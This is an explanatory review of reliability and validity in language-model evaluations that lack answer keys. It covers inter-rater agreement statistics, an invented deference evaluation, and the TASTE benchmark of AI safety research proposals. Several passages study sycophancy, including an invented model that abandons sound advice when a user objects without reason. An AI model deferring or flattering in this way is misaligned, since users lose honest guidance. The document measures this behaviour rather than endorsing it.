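# Validity and reliability of language-model evaluations without reference answers or rubrics

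## What an evaluation measures when there is no answer key

Most evaluations give a language model questions or tasks and score it by the share of its replies that match a list of right answers. Nobody can write such a list for much of what people now ask of these models. There is no answer key for whether an argument about free will is good, whether a research proposal is worth a year of work, or how a model should treat a user who rejects its advice. Researchers evaluate models on such matters anyway. They should then explain whether the result would be the same if the evaluation were repeated (its reliability) and whether the result means what they take it to mean (its validity). Both ideas come from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational testing, and predate language models by decades.

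### Scoring with a key, with a rubric, and with neither

The simplest method is for a rater to score the reply against a reference answer written in advance. This is nearly mechanical when the answer is a number. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which uses questions about perovskite solar cells, the grader receives the candidate answer, the correct value and a rule for how far off a number may be. Free-text answers are harder to score. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models' replies to 737 free-text questions with references written by legal experts. Some of its automatic measures score overlap with the expert's exact words and one scores closeness in meaning, but none of these checks whether the reply gets the law right. A good answer can also score poorly because it differs from the reference.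 *DREAM* (2026) raises this concern about research reports, where the reference may itself be mediocre or out of date.

A rubric is a set of written criteria for assigning scores. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses legal tasks from the company Harvey. The rubrics for these tasks award points for particular elements of structure, style and substance and subtract points for invented facts or irrelevant material. Other rubrics describe each level of a scale, typically 1 to 5, and the rater picks the description that fits best.

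The label "reference-free" is easy to misread, because an evaluation without a reference answer may still give its raters a long list of instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the inputs of a model judge, a language model that rates or compares models' replies. The judge regularly receives criteria, while a reference answer is optional.

Without a reference answer or a rubric, a rater can still give each reply an overall rating in response to a one-line question. The rater can also compare two replies and choose the better one, which avoids having to define what each score means. These methods are usually called direct assessment and pairwise comparison, the terms used in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Another approach is to look for regularities across many replies instead of judging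 individual ones. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models to advise a household on how to vote on a water-quality policy that would cost it a yearly tax. No single vote is correct, but the share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises, and anyone can check whether it does.

Evaluators sometimes choose to work without a rubric. Yang and colleagues review the case against rubrics, which is that they limit raters to the dimensions the rubric's author thought of, while experienced professionals often recognise qualities they cannot list beforehand. Without a rubric, however, raters lose the written record of reasons behind each score. Yang and colleagues also observe that every scoring method is itself a definition of quality, so there is no independent standard for choosing between methods. If overall ratings favour one model and comparisons favour another,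 neither result can show that the other is wrong.

### Judging quality and probing tendencies

One of the two purposes of such evaluations is to judge the quality of work that has no available ground truth, such as philosophical arguments and research proposals. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains expert ratings of philosophical arguments. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5. Raters in both studies had a rubric but no reference answer. The working assumption is that some arguments and proposals really are better than others, and that experts can partly tell which.

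The other purpose is to find out what a model tends to do. A probe is a question or task with no right answer, used to reveal a tendency. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents models with scenarios in which a user wants advice on choosing between two courses of action, such as an empathetic one and a detached one. The models answered in their own words, and a model judge recorded which action each reply recommended but did not grade the wording. Such a probe is meant to measure a propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes propensity, what a model tends to do, from capability, what it could do if it tried.

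What an evaluation needs from a rater depends on its purpose. When experts judge a proposal, the evaluation is meant to measure their taste. That taste introduces error when the aim is to learn whether a model gives way to users, because a rater who admires a tactful reply may score its tact rather than whether the model gave way. The same ratings can look suitable for both purposes, and the scores alone don't show which one they fit.

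### The terms

An evaluation's construct is the property it is meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which are directly observable. For example, the number of apologies in a hundred replies is a criterion, while deference is a construct, because someone has to decide which behaviors count as deference.

A simple count of changed answers includes those a model changed for a good reason, which presumably are not deference in the objectionable sense. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives an example, using the field's word for undue agreement with users or flattery of them. Claude Opus 5 looked much more robust to a user's suggestion than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also revised its answer far less often when a more credible source made the same suggestion, even where revision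 was warranted (27% against 98%). A low deference score may therefore reflect a tendency to keep an answer even when there is good reason to change it.

Reliability is the extent to which a result stays the same when the raters, runs, wording or questions change, and it can be high for one of these changes and low for another. Taubenfeld and colleagues drew 20 replies per scenario from each model, and on average more than 91% of them recommended the same action, even in scenarios that divided human raters evenly. This shows high reliability across runs of the same text, but not whether the recommendations would stay the same if the scenario were rephrased. Reliability also depends on the raters. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, from the American Educational Research Association's testing standards, treats variation between qualified raters as a source of error.

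Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a test's scores. Salaudeen and colleagues take this view from the same standards, and it makes validity a property of the interpretation rather than of the test. Ratings that are good evidence that a model sounds apologetic might be bad evidence that it gives in. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) states the standard position that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

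A disposition is a tendency to act or judge in a particular way under certain conditions, which persists when the wording, format and style of the exchange change. It need not be the largest influence on what a model writes. In *EigenBench* (2025), five models each played five roles, such as a utilitarian or a corporate one. The role accounted for 79% of the variance in their value-alignment scores, and the underlying model accounted for 21%, the part that could reflect a disposition.

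A stylistic habit is a recurring way of phrasing or formatting replies that doesn't change the judgement or action they convey. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) gives a human example it calls the rote apology, such as the scripted "Sorry for the delay" from an operator who would say it to any caller. Response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, one label or one position whatever the item's content. The standard example is acquiescence, which *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) describes as endorsing items toward one pole of the scale regardless of their content. Both models and the people who rate them can have a response bias.

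Habits and biases are often at least as stable as dispositions, so finding that a pattern persists is a poor way to tell them apart. Evaluators have to change something, such as the phrasing or the order of the options, and see whether the judgement changes too.

### Observed score, true score and error

The standard model, classical test theory, fits on a line:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* defines T as the average of X over hypothetical repetitions of the same test under identical circumstances, and E as the difference between one particular result and that average. E therefore averages zero without any assumption that errors cancel, because T already includes any part of them that does not.

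Reliability is then the share of the observed variance, across the models under test, that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

"True" here means only "what the procedure gives on average". To bring in the construct, split T into D, the score a model deserves given how much of the construct it has, and S, a systematic error that recurs on every repetition:

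X = D + S + E

Averaging over ten independent repetitions cuts the variance of the random error, E, to a tenth but leaves the systematic error, S, unchanged. Chehbouni and colleagues link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

If the systematic error S is the same for every model, it shifts the absolute scores but doesn't change the ranking. If S differs between models, it can raise measured reliability. Suppose Var(D) and Var(E) are both 0.2 and there is no systematic error. Reliability is then 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. If raters also respond to a feature of style that differs between models and is unrelated to the construct, so that Var(S) is 0.6, reliability rises to 0.8 / 1.0, or 0.8, which many researchers would consider respectable. But the share of the variance that reflects the construct falls from 50% to 20%.

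Language models offer plenty of candidates for S. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, extend the classical model for them:

score on an item = true score on the item + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + random error

The settings include the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the context includes any standing instructions to the model. Jo and Wilson treat these terms as systematic shifts. An evaluator who uses a single wording holds the wording term constant, so its effect is included in the average and repeating the test cannot reveal it.

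An evaluation can give highly repeatable results without being valid. In Alexander and Kling's survey, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, voted yes in all 600 of its first-round draws, even when the tax was 3,000 dollars a year for five years on a household income of 75,000. Yet when they asked the same model for the highest tax worth paying, its median answers ranged from 575 to 1,650 dollars, for a richer household. They had not swapped the order of the Yes and No options, and they allow that a bias towards yes could explain the unanimous votes. In the solar-cell study, a model judge regraded 300 items and repeated its verdict 99.7% of the time with the correct answer in front of it and 97.3% of the time without any help, so its repeatability hardly depended on whether it had been told the answer.

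### An invented example: deference to a user who says no

The evaluation in this example is invented, as are its models and numbers. It has 40 open prompts. In each, a user has asked for advice, the model has given some, and the user rejects it without offering a reason or a new fact. Leaving these out keeps the evaluation from counting justified changes of mind as deference. The model replies freely. Raters read the exchange and score how much the model defers to the user, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). They have no reference reply and no description of what earns a 3. A model's score is its average over raters and prompts.

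In one of the 40 prompts, the user wants to resign before finding another job. The model has advised waiting for a signed contract, and the user replies that this is bad advice. Model A writes "You're right, I'm sorry", and then recommends waiting for a signed contract. In all 40 prompts, it agrees with the user and apologises, then repeats its original advice. Model B never apologises. In 20 prompts it stands by its advice, and in the other 20 it drops the advice without comment and helps the user do the opposite.

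If deference means giving up the advice, Model A deserves a 1 on every prompt. Model B deserves a 5 on half the prompts and a 1 on the rest, which averages 3. Suppose the raters judge mostly by tone and give Model A an average of 4 and Model B an average of 2. The systematic error is +3 for Model A and −1 for Model B, which reverses their ranking. A second run would produce similar averages because Model A apologises every time, and additional raters who judge the same way would agree with the first ones.

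Real models can change their tone without changing their claims. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who challenged an answer. About 33% of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. Among replies without an apology, 68% kept it, so an apology was weak evidence of a change. Tone can also affect scores. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite comments from a Reddit forum on personal conflicts to engage more considerately with the poster while still finding them in the wrong. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but scores on common measures of social sycophancy rose. Those measures were automated, and careful human raters might do better.

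Model A's score of 4 is arguably not a mistake if the aim is to measure social yielding. Telling users that they are right when they have given no reason is a kind of yielding, and Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may mistake an apology for a correction. But social yielding is a different construct from giving up the advice, and the one-line instruction left each rater to choose which one to score.

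## How agreement between raters is calculated

To find out whether raters are scoring the same thing, researchers usually have several of them score the same replies and compare the results. Raters can match by giving each reply the same score, or by putting the replies in the same order even if one rater is always harsher. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (2026), a protocol for a review of measurement methods, uses "agreement" for identical scores and "reliability" for the ability to tell the rated objects apart. The common coefficients depend on agreement and reliability to different degrees, so the same ratings can produce a high value on one coefficient and a low value on another.

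### Yes/no labels

Suppose two raters label 100 replies yes or no for deference. Each says yes to 90 of them, and they give the same label to 84. Both must then have said yes to 82 replies and no to 2. They disagree on the other 16, with each rater saying yes to 8 of those.

Raw agreement is therefore 84%. But two people who each say yes nine times out of ten would often match even if neither had read the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

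kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree on average if each kept the same rate of yes and no but their labels were unrelated. Here it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is then 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

Now suppose that each rater says yes to only 50 replies and they still agree on 84, 42 yes and 42 no. Chance agreement falls to 0.50, so kappa rises to 0.34 / 0.50, or 0.68, even though the raters disagree as often as before.

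### When one label dominates

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect as a paradox of kappa. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) quotes them and adds a case in which 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.375. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), the raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models on one attribute, and kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives every model the same score, because chance agreement is then also 13/14. On another attribute, the raters agreed on all 14 models and kappa was again 0.00. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 unless every score is identical. The formula is then zero divided by zero, so the 0.00 reported there is a convention and carries no information about the raters.

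Critics of kappa object to its chance term. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), the statistician Kilem Gwet argues that the term treats every rating as if it were assigned at random, though raters presumably assigned most of them by looking at the item. Gwet's alternative, AC1, differs from kappa only in its chance term, which for yes/no labels is 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of yes labels. In the skewed example, this term is 0.18, so AC1 is 0.66 / 0.82, or 0.80. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec and colleagues, 2017) notes that the term can never exceed 0.5. Another alternative, PABAK, fixes chance agreement at 0.5 for any mix of labels and gives 0.68 in the same example.

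According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, Kraemer and colleagues defend kappa on the grounds that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the rated subjects are very alike. If nearly every reply is deferential, the raters have little to tell apart, and a low kappa reflects that. In the example, of the 10 replies that one rater labelled no, the other labelled only 2 no, so these raters would give almost no help to an evaluator looking for the few replies that were not deferential.

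Two raters whose labels are unrelated, each saying yes 90% of the time, would agree on about 82 replies in 100. Kappa would be 0, PABAK 0.64 and AC1 0.78. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn that AC1 and PABAK can be positive for raters who draw their labels independently from the same skewed distribution. The AC1 of 0.80 in the example is barely higher than the 0.78 for unrelated raters, so it is poor evidence that the raters recognised the same thing.

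Kappa is unstable here. If the two raters had agreed on two more "no" replies, with their totals unchanged, kappa would have tripled to 0.33. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less than kappa from sample to sample. They also cite Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) gives AC1 less support than its results suggest. It compared coefficients over a million two-by-two tables and found kappa a poor estimator and AC1 a good one, but its benchmark was Holley and Guilford's G, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Kappa was bound to do badly against this benchmark wherever one label dominates.

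Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, then reporting it with the raw agreement, the share of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. They also recommend looking at agreement on each label separately. In the example, the other rater matched 91% of the yes labels and 20% of the no labels. These two figures describe the problem better than any single coefficient. An evaluator can also have the raters label a more even mix of replies, though the resulting kappa applies to that mix, not to the model's usual replies.

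### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally, whether the two ratings are 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller disagreements less. In its quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the ratings, so the penalty for 1 and 5 is sixteen times the penalty for 4 and 5. In the geospatial study, when raters disagreed about how easy the models were to access and deploy, their ratings were always one level apart. The quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912, and the unweighted value was lower.

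Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is the average difference between scores that different raters gave the same reply. Expected disagreement is the average difference between scores drawn from the whole data set, regardless of which replies they belong to. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents alpha as a general measure of how far data from several observers or instruments can be trusted. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The evaluator chooses how to measure a difference. For example, labels can be counted as the same or different, and numbers can be compared by the squared distance between them, as in *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on a software package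 of that name.

For two raters and unordered labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but not identical, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes them as equivalent. Alpha calculates expected disagreement from the raters' pooled labels and includes a small correction for sample size, while kappa keeps each rater's rates separate. In the skewed example, alpha is 0.12 and kappa is 0.11.

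The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters or random error. The absolute-agreement version counts a rater's general harshness as error, while the consistency version ignores it. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value indicates a systematic difference between raters.

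The coefficients can differ widely on the same scores. For example, a strict rater might give four replies scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, while a lenient rater gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Coefficient | Data it suits | What it rewards | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Labels | Identical scores | 0.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels, two raters | Identical scores, beyond chance | −0.23 |
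| Quadratic weighted kappa | Ordered scale, two raters | Close scores | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | Numerical scores, any number of raters, gaps allowed | Close scores | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Numerical scores, two or more raters | Close scores | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | Numerical scores, two or more raters | Same order and spacing | 1.00 |

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) approximates weighted kappa as the ordinary correlation multiplied by a factor that drops below 1 when the raters' averages or spreads differ. The correlation here is 1, so kappa is below 1 only because of the one-point gap.

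Whether that gap matters depends on how the scores are used. If both raters score every model and only the ranking counts, the gap doesn't matter. If the evaluator counts replies scored 4 or more as deferential, the strict rater finds one such reply and the lenient rater finds two. If the strict rater scores one model while the lenient rater scores another, the difference between the raters will look like a difference between the models.

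Real scores can also be highly consistent without agreeing exactly. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three language models grade 996 pupils' science answers against reference answers, three times each. GPT's consistency ICC was 0.977 for the average of three runs and 0.935 for a single run, yet any two runs gave identical scores only 36% of the time. Exact matches were hard to achieve because each score was an average of five ratings, and the typical difference was about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. The three models also ranked the answers similarly, with correlations of about 0.9, but some graded more strictly than others. When Zhao and Li counted scores of 3 or more as correct, GPT identified 69% of the correct answers and the stricter Qianwen only 50%.

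### Cronbach's alpha and the average of several raters

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha as a measure of agreement between raters. It comes from testing, where it shows how strongly the items of a test move together, and this use treats the raters as the items. Ishikawa (2023), in *Effects of Raters' L1, Assessment Experience, and Teaching Experience*, gives the formula:

Cronbach's alpha = N × c / (v + (N − 1) × c)

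N is the number of raters, v is the average variance of a rater's scores, and c is the average covariance between two raters' scores, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Adding a point to every score one rater gives changes neither v nor c, so the strict and lenient raters above have a Cronbach's alpha of 1.00 even though they never give the same score.

Cronbach's alpha also grows with the number of raters, even if they agree no better. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, point out that an average correlation of 0.10 between raters gives an alpha of 0.90 when there are 80 raters. They also asked ten students how much the people in photographs resembled the student's own mother or father, a question on which the students had no reason to agree. For unfamiliar faces, the average correlation between students was 0.08,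 but alpha was 0.48.

What Cronbach's alpha estimates is the reliability of the raters' average. That is a useful quantity, because evaluations usually report averages. The Spearman–Brown formula gives it from the reliability of a single rater, r:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.40, true scores account for 0.40 of the variance and error for 0.60. Averaging the ratings of four raters divides the error variance by four, to 0.15, and raises reliability to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 0.73. Reaching 0.80 would take six raters, and reaching 0.90 would take fourteen. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) observe that many language-processing studies use averaged ratings but report only the reliability of individual ones, and so understate the quality of their data.

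The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which is false if they all respond to an apologetic tone. If deference accounts for 0.4 of the variance in one rater's scores, a shared response to tone for 0.2 and individual error for 0.4, the measured reliability of one rater is 0.6. The formula then gives 0.86 for the average of four raters, but only 57% of the variance in that average reflects deference. With more raters, the measured reliability would approach 1, but the share due to deference would never exceed two thirds.

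### How unreliable ratings weaken correlations

Rating error also lowers the correlation between the ratings and anything else. If the errors in the two measures are independent of each other and of the true scores,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose an evaluator compares the raters' deference scores with an automatic measure of how much of the original advice each reply keeps. The true correlation has a magnitude of 0.70, and the automatic measure has a reliability of 0.80. The evaluator will see a correlation of about 0.40 in magnitude with one rater of reliability 0.40, and about 0.53 with the average of four such raters. Someone who saw only the lower figure might conclude that the two measures are only weakly related.

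The same formula limits how closely a model judge can correlate with human raters. A judge that reproduced the true scores would correlate at only √0.40, or 0.63, with a single rater, and at 0.85 with the average of four. Uto derived such limits for essay grading and checked them by simulation. At the highest noise level, two simulated raters had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.48 with each other, while the true scores had a kappa of 0.80 with the raters' average. An automatic grader can therefore agree with the average of two people's scores more closely than the two people agree with each other.

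Researchers sometimes estimate the true correlation between two measures by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. This is risky if the measures share an error. For instance, if reply length affects both the raters' scores and the automatic measure, the shared error can raise the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further.

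### A writing study with 80 raters

Few studies have enough raters to show what happens when researchers drop some of them. *The ICNALE Global Rating Archives* (Ishikawa, 2024) describes one that does, in which 80 people each scored the same 140 short English essays, nearly all by students in Asia. Each rater gave an overall score out of 100 and then scores out of 10 on ten criteria such as accuracy and logicality. The raters had a rubric and a guidebook and had to pass a test before starting. They also had to keep the average of their overall scores between 45 and 55 and the standard deviation between 20 and 30.

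Ishikawa's 2023 study, which uses speeches from the same archive, reports Cronbach's alphas mostly above 0.80 and as high as 0.99. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) instead uses Krippendorff's alpha for the essays, to measure absolute agreement. Across all 80 raters, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.297 for the overall score and 0.172 to 0.278 for the ten criteria.

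Bannò and colleagues mention severity, inconsistent use of the scale and different readings of the criteria as possible causes of the disagreement. If the raters kept to their limits, severity can explain little of the disagreement over the overall score. The raters' averages would all be between 45 and 55, so their variance would be at most 25, while each rater's own scores would have a variance of at least 400. Most of the disagreement must then have been about which essays were better, or by how much.

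Bannò and colleagues next selected the most consistent raters by fitting a Rasch model, which predicts each score from the writer's level and the rater's severity. For each rater they calculated the infit, a weighted average of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. An infit near 1 means that the rater's scores deviate about as much as the model predicts. They kept only the 12 of 80 raters whose infit was between 0.5 and 1.5 on all eleven scales. Krippendorff's alpha for the overall score rose from 0.297 to 0.579, and the values for the ten criteria rose to between 0.409 and 0.542.

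Some of the 68 excluded raters were probably careless or erratic. But the model's predictions come from everyone's scores and reflect the prevailing idea of a good essay, so a rater who consistently cared more about originality than grammar could also fit badly. Ishikawa had deliberately recruited a varied group, including business people as well as English teachers and speakers of 20 first languages, on the grounds that a wide range of people read such writing. Excluding raters may have removed some of the variety that the archive was meant to capture. The higher figure is also probably somewhat optimistic, since it comes from the same ratings that Bannò and colleagues used to choose the raters.

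Selecting 12 of the 80 raters may not have made the average score more reliable. If Krippendorff's alpha is taken as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.97 for the average of all 80 raters and 0.94 for the average of the 12. Bannò and colleagues still had a reason to select raters, because they wanted consistent reference scores. The case for selecting raters is weaker in an evaluation without a rubric, because there is no written standard for judging which raters understood the task correctly. Evaluators who select raters should report their selection rule and, as Bannò and colleagues did, agreement before and after selection.

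### Conventional cut-offs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the common convention that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. Landis and Koch used similar cutoffs, calling values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

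Whether a result passes such a cutoff depends on the balance of the labels, the choice of statistic and the number of raters averaged. In the deference example, the same 84% agreement passes the 0.6 cutoff when the labels are balanced but falls far below it when they are skewed. With the skewed labels, an evaluator could report 0.11 (kappa), 0.68 (PABAK) or 0.80 (AC1). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) accordingly rejects the use of Landis and Koch's labels for AC1. A reliability of 0.40 for one rater looks unacceptable, but the average of six such raters' scores has a respectable reliability of 0.80.

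With 100 replies, the balanced kappa of 0.68 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.82. This includes both cut-offs, so the sample is too small to show whether the true value is above or below either one. James recommends reporting such intervals and cites Wong and colleagues, who criticise fixed thresholds as too rigid for subjective tasks.

A better test is whether rating error could change the conclusion. The deference evaluation compares averages over 40 prompts, not single replies. Suppose one rater's reliability is only 0.40 and the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of one point. If the errors are independent across prompts, the standard error is about 0.16 points for a model's average and about 0.22 for the difference between two models. A one-point gap between the models would be clear despite the poor agreement on single replies, but a gap of 0.3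 could be due to random error. Averaging would not reduce a systematic error, such as a rater's preference for apologies.

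## How far experts agree when quality is a matter of judgement

Averaging over many prompts makes up for poor agreement on single replies only if the raters are responding, at least partly, to the same thing. Raters can point to the sentence where a model abandoned its advice, but they have less to point to when they call a research idea unpromising, and two experts may disagree about it without either being mistaken. Two projects have measured how far experts agree on such matters, using research proposals and philosophical arguments.

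### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark to test whether models can tell promising AI safety research proposals from weaker ones. Nobody knows which proposals are really better, so the labels are the preferences of ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience.

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It was first given 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic, and it inferred questions that might have prompted them. The team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by language models, left three proposals for each of 45 questions.

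Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, using a short scoring guide but no correct answers. The guide defined the overall score, from 1 to 5, by the kind of author who might have had the idea. A 1 was a typical idea from a language model, a 3 was at the level of a research fellow, and a 5 at that of an experienced full-time researcher. Two raters could therefore agree about every feature of a proposal and still score it differently because they had met different fellows. The guide also told raters to concentrate on topics where they could form preferences that an experienced researcher in the area would share. Raters reported their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong.

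The researchers first worked alone, with 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. They then spent an hour discussing the same questions with a partner, after which both could revise their scores. The other two researchers formed a separate pair. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal when comparing two. Excluding ties, guessing would give 50% agreement.

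### Agreement before and after discussion

Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The results below are for proposals that answered the same question, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
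| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for strong-confidence judgements, from 59% to 68%. Even if all the comparisons were independent, that difference would have a standard error of more than eight points, so it could easily be due to chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons after discussion, and that researcher's agreement was only about two points higher than it had been across all first judgements.

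Better evidence that discussion helped comes from cases where a confident researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart. Agreement in these cases was 46% before discussion and 83% after. The samples are tiny (26 and 18 comparisons), but the difference is large. For proposals that answered different questions, the figures were 59% and 79%.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging the partners' first scores would work as well as discussion. The averages gave 57% agreement, compared with 59% for the confident researchers' own first scores. Baig and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion adds information. But averaging two scores this noisy should raise agreement by only a couple of points, and a test with 44 comparisons was unlikely to detect such a small gain.

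### What filtering does to the score

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They used that researcher's preference as the label. The two proposals in a pair could answer different questions. A few proposals appeared in many of the resulting 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, involving 50 of the 135 proposals.

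The team estimates that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The estimate compares the scores that the other discussion pair gave the two proposals. These scores may come from different people, because often neither researcher in that pair had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues think this slightly understates agreement, because people use the scale differently. In their summary of the study, they report 83% agreement on proposal pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but these were only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% estimate also depends on which pairs the team removed to meet the ten-appearance limit. When the team removed pairs at random instead, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

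The 77% agreement is for filtered pairs, which at least one researcher found clear-cut. For two ordinary proposals answering the same question, agreement was about 50%. A model that reached 77% would match researchers on the clear cases, but its score would be little evidence of how it handles the close decisions that take up much of a real selection meeting.

There is still good reason to filter, because a label that other researchers confirm only half the time can't be used to distinguish a good judge from a bad one. Baig and colleagues ran into this problem when they had researchers compare the model's proposals with paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time, and raters agreed with each other about 50% of the time. Raters choosing at random would have produced the same results, so the comparison doesn't show that the two kinds were equally good.

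The filter also affects whose judgement counts. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four of the ten supplied none. A researcher who often feels confident and uses the ends of the scale contributes more labels than a cautious one. That confidence may reflect expertise or temperament.

Baig and colleagues collected ratings on 24 more questions from four of the researchers, but left them out of the main dataset. They consider these ratings lower quality because agreement was much lower. They may be right, since they generated the proposals in a slightly different way. But if low agreement always counts as a sign of bad data, researchers can never find that experts simply disagree.

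### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, whose scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. If all 19 models guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%, so the top score alone is weak evidence of research judgement. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just lucky. It scored 48% at its low reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, and improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

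Newer models did not do consistently better. Claude Opus 5, the most recent of the 19, came out in July 2026 and scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%. Seven models scored below 50%. A score far below 50% would mean that a model's preferences consistently conflict with the researchers', but with 92 pairs even the lowest score, 41%, could be due to chance.

Some of the models' errors came from ignoring an instruction in the scoring guide. Raters were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals did so well enough. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the proposals answered different questions but only 31% when they answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs. These models apparently favoured the proposal that answered the question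 better, which is a different problem from poor research taste.

The 77% human agreement comes from researchers who had each discussed the proposals with a partner, whereas the models worked alone. With the same filters, researchers who had not yet discussed the proposals agreed with each other 59% of the time on different-question pairs and 46% on same-question pairs. These figures are not directly comparable with the models' scores, because both researchers in each comparison were giving first impressions, but they suggest that much of the human advantage depends on discussion. The advantage also depends on the four most frequent proposals. Without the pairs that contain them, estimated human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8.

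### Philosophical arguments and a seven-part rubric

Cooper and colleagues study questions that have no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, such as whether people have free will. They assume that it is easier to judge an argument in context than a conclusion. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection about infinite utilities is irrelevant if the person defending utilitarianism has limited the theory to finite cases.

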